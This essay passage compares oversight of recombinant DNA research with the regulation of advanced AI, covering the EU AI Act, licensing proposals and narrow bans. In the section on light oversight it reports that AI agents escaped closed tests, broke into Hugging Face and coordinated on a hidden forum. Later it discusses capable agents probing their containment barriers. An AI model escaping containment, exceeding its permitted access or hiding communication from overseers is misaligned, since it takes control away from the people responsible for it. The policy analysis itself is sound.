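The organisers of Asilomar chose the participants, and most of those who voted belonged to the field they were regulating. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research. The organisers considered inviting him but did not. At the opening session, David Baltimore ruled out discussion of altering human genes or of military uses.

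Money was also involved. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the call for a moratorium four months earlier. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks, but most people at Asilomar were unaware of it.

The NIH had a conflict of interest too, since it paid for the research it was policing. A committee's first draft of the guidelines was weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. Most of the protesters were scientists, 48 of whom signed a joint letter, and the committee tightened the draft. This suggests that a profession can include its own critics, but the insiders might have settled for the weaker draft if nobody had leaked or complained.

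Britain and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had outsiders help oversee recombinant DNA research without stopping it. Britain's Health and Safety Commission could legally enforce the rules in industrial, government and university laboratories. In Cambridge, a board made up mostly of ordinary citizens held public hearings in 1977, and the city then required extra containment and health monitoring. The NIH later reserved a third of the seats on its advisory committee for nonscientists.

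The critics were right that a few specialists had decided for everyone whether to develop the technology, and Peterson notes that many of the participants agreed. This criticism is weaker against the safety rules, which outsiders were able to adopt and enforce. But this was an easy test of self-regulation, because the hazard was small and commercial pressure was only beginning.

### AI companies under light oversight

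In July 2026, a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a closed test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) counts more than 700 agents, all running on two OpenAI models. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a hidden forum, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Anthropic reported similar escapes during its own tests.

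Both companies lost control of their agents while running tests, even though they had large safety teams. Nobody had banned this work, and neither company was hiding from a regulator. This casts doubt on what people who defend open development often assume, that responsible companies working in public will be careful enough.

#### What binds the companies and what doesn't

The European Union's AI Act sets the strongest binding rules these companies now face. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that makers of the most advanced models must deal with risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, have outside experts test these models, and report serious incidents.

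These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the attack on Hugging Face came just before that date. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order a company to make changes, and fine it €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028.

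Much of the other oversight of AI is voluntary. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Companies write their own safety policies and can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Even the EU's code of practice, which shows companies how to meet their legal duties, is optional, and Meta had not signed it by July.

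On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately asked for stricter rules, citing their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). So a company can hold back a valuable product without a law requiring it. But the company also decides when to end the pause, and its competitors don't have to join it.

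#### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.) On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents.

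Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists three days later that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In either case, the regulator depended on the company to notice the problem and describe it honestly.

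The AI Office has also had trouble getting access to the technology. By May 2026, Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, without getting access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now insist on access, but it also needs staff who know what to look for. The signatories of an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, warn that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used.

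Lawyers dispute how far the Act covers the agent attacks, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The events of 2026 are strong evidence that light oversight does not prevent serious accidents. They also show one advantage of lawful development, because OpenAI acknowledged the attack and regulators could question the company, whereas a hidden project would have had every reason to stay silent. But the attack can't show that strict oversight fails, since the only regulator that was due to receive strong powers did not yet have them.

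### What strict oversight of AI might look like

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a company to get a licence before it trains a powerful general-purpose model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe a system that would. A company would have to show that a model was safe before training it, and regulators would also control whether it could release the weights or offer the model online. (Scher also led the work on the draft AI treaty.)

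Three American agencies have served as models for oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through several stages of testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Each agency can refuse approval, and without it a company cannot lawfully sell or operate its product.

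Mark and Scher worry that agencies write rules too slowly for a field that moves as fast as AI. The history of recombinant DNA suggests one solution, a short moratorium that could give agencies time. The NIH needed about 16 months to turn the Asilomar statement into guidelines, and it could take that long because scientists had stopped the riskiest experiments while they waited. AI companies have no general agreement to wait, so an agency that took 16 months would be writing rules for models the companies had already replaced. The American bill's pause on advanced systems is meant to give regulators that time.

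Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of AI are too varied for one agency to understand, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He also rejects government ownership, partly because a state project might not be able to employ foreigners, who make up as many as half of the research staff at leading companies. He would require companies to disclose the most serious risks, and have private organisations check their claims.

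Ball's point about scope is a good objection to an agency that licenses every use of AI, but a weaker one to an agency that licenses only the training of the few most capable models and looks for a short list of dangers. The private inspectors he proposes could supply expertise that governments lack. But unless the inspectors can stop a project, a company may read a worrying audit and carry on.

### Five technologies compared

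The table applies the conditions to five technologies. The scores are rough judgements, and "disputed" means that informed people disagree about the answer.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe form exists | Not for bombs; disputed for national reactors | Not for weapons; yes for most medical research | Hardly any | Yes, for most experiments | **Disputed** |
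| Lawful work pays better than hiding | For most states | For most scientists | Yes, with substitutes to sell | Yes | For companies; disputed for governments |
| Dangerous steps stand out | Partly | Rarely | Mostly | Mostly | Disputed |
| Overseers know enough | Yes, especially since the 1990s | The treaty has no inspectors | Yes | Yes, but their independence is disputed | Not yet |
| Warning comes in time | Usually | No | Yes | Never seriously tested | Disputed |
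| Lawful uses are few or replaceable | Yes for bombs; no for reactors | Yes for weapons | Yes | No | No for existing AI; disputed for superintelligence |
| Any activity leaves a trace | Usually | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Only large training runs |

CFCs suit a ban on nearly every count, and recombinant DNA suits oversight. The choice is harder for biological weapons, because a weapon has no safe form to license and a ban is very hard to check. Imperiale and Casadevall note that the Biological Weapons Convention has 188 members and that no state is documented to have attacked another with germs in the convention's 50 years. That is encouraging, but the Soviet programme shows that a country can break its promise not to make a weapon even if it never uses it.

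#### Whether advanced AI has a safe form

Whether a safe form of the technology exists is the most important disputed entry, because the others matter much less if none does. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is nothing safe to license yet, but the AI companies evidently expect that to change. Existing chatbots don't resolve the dispute, since a method that controls a weaker system may fail on a stronger one.

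The attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI could not reliably contain the agents it was testing, but not that reliable containment is impossible. Unlike Brenner's microbes, which were too feeble to live outside the laboratory, a capable agent can look for weaknesses in every barrier around it. If the skill that gets it through one barrier also gets it through the next, the two barriers are no longer independent, and the 1 in 100,000 chance in the earlier example could rise to nearly 1 in 1,000.

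Dangerous steps are also hard to identify in AI development. Anthropic's Mythos model can find flaws in the software that banks and power plants use. Anthropic gave companies access so they could repair those flaws, but an attacker could use the same ability to break in. Regulators may not learn what a model can do until somebody has trained it, which is too late if the model is dangerous during testing.

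If advanced AI has a safe form, it resembles recombinant DNA in that it has many lawful uses, companies want to sell it to the public, and people can rank its hazards by severity. If it has no safe form, the case for prohibition is much stronger, but inspectors could reliably detect only large training runs.

### Narrow bans with lawful work around them

Most of the lasting arrangements combine bans with oversight. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows inspected reactors, the ozone treaty allows CFCs as an ingredient for other chemicals, and American law allows embryo editing in most laboratories but not in clinics. The Asilomar rules likewise banned only a short list of experiments.

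The EU has started to do this with AI. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. An image generator can comply with the ban and still do nearly everything its honest customers want. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. On the same day as the ban, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

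A narrow ban gives inspectors a clear rule to enforce, and developers have a reason to obey it because they can still do related work legally. It also keeps experts in the field who can tell when the ban covers too much or too little. Berg and colleagues deferred the experiments they ruled out only "at this time", and the NIH later moved many other experiments into lower risk categories as it learned more. A complete ban on the field would have left regulators with much less of the evidence they needed to relax it.

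But legal work can also hide banned work. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it secretly enriched uranium, and Biopreparat made real vaccines while secretly developing biological weapons. Where cheating is a serious risk, a government may have to ban some harmless work too, so that inspectors have fewer sites to check. The draft AI treaty does this by limiting large training runs.

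Narrow bans also tend to last when few people badly want what they forbid. A geneticist in 1975 could give up cloning toxin genes and still hope to make insulin. Even a narrowly worded ban on superintelligence would be broad in practice for the leading AI companies, because they are competing to build more capable general systems.
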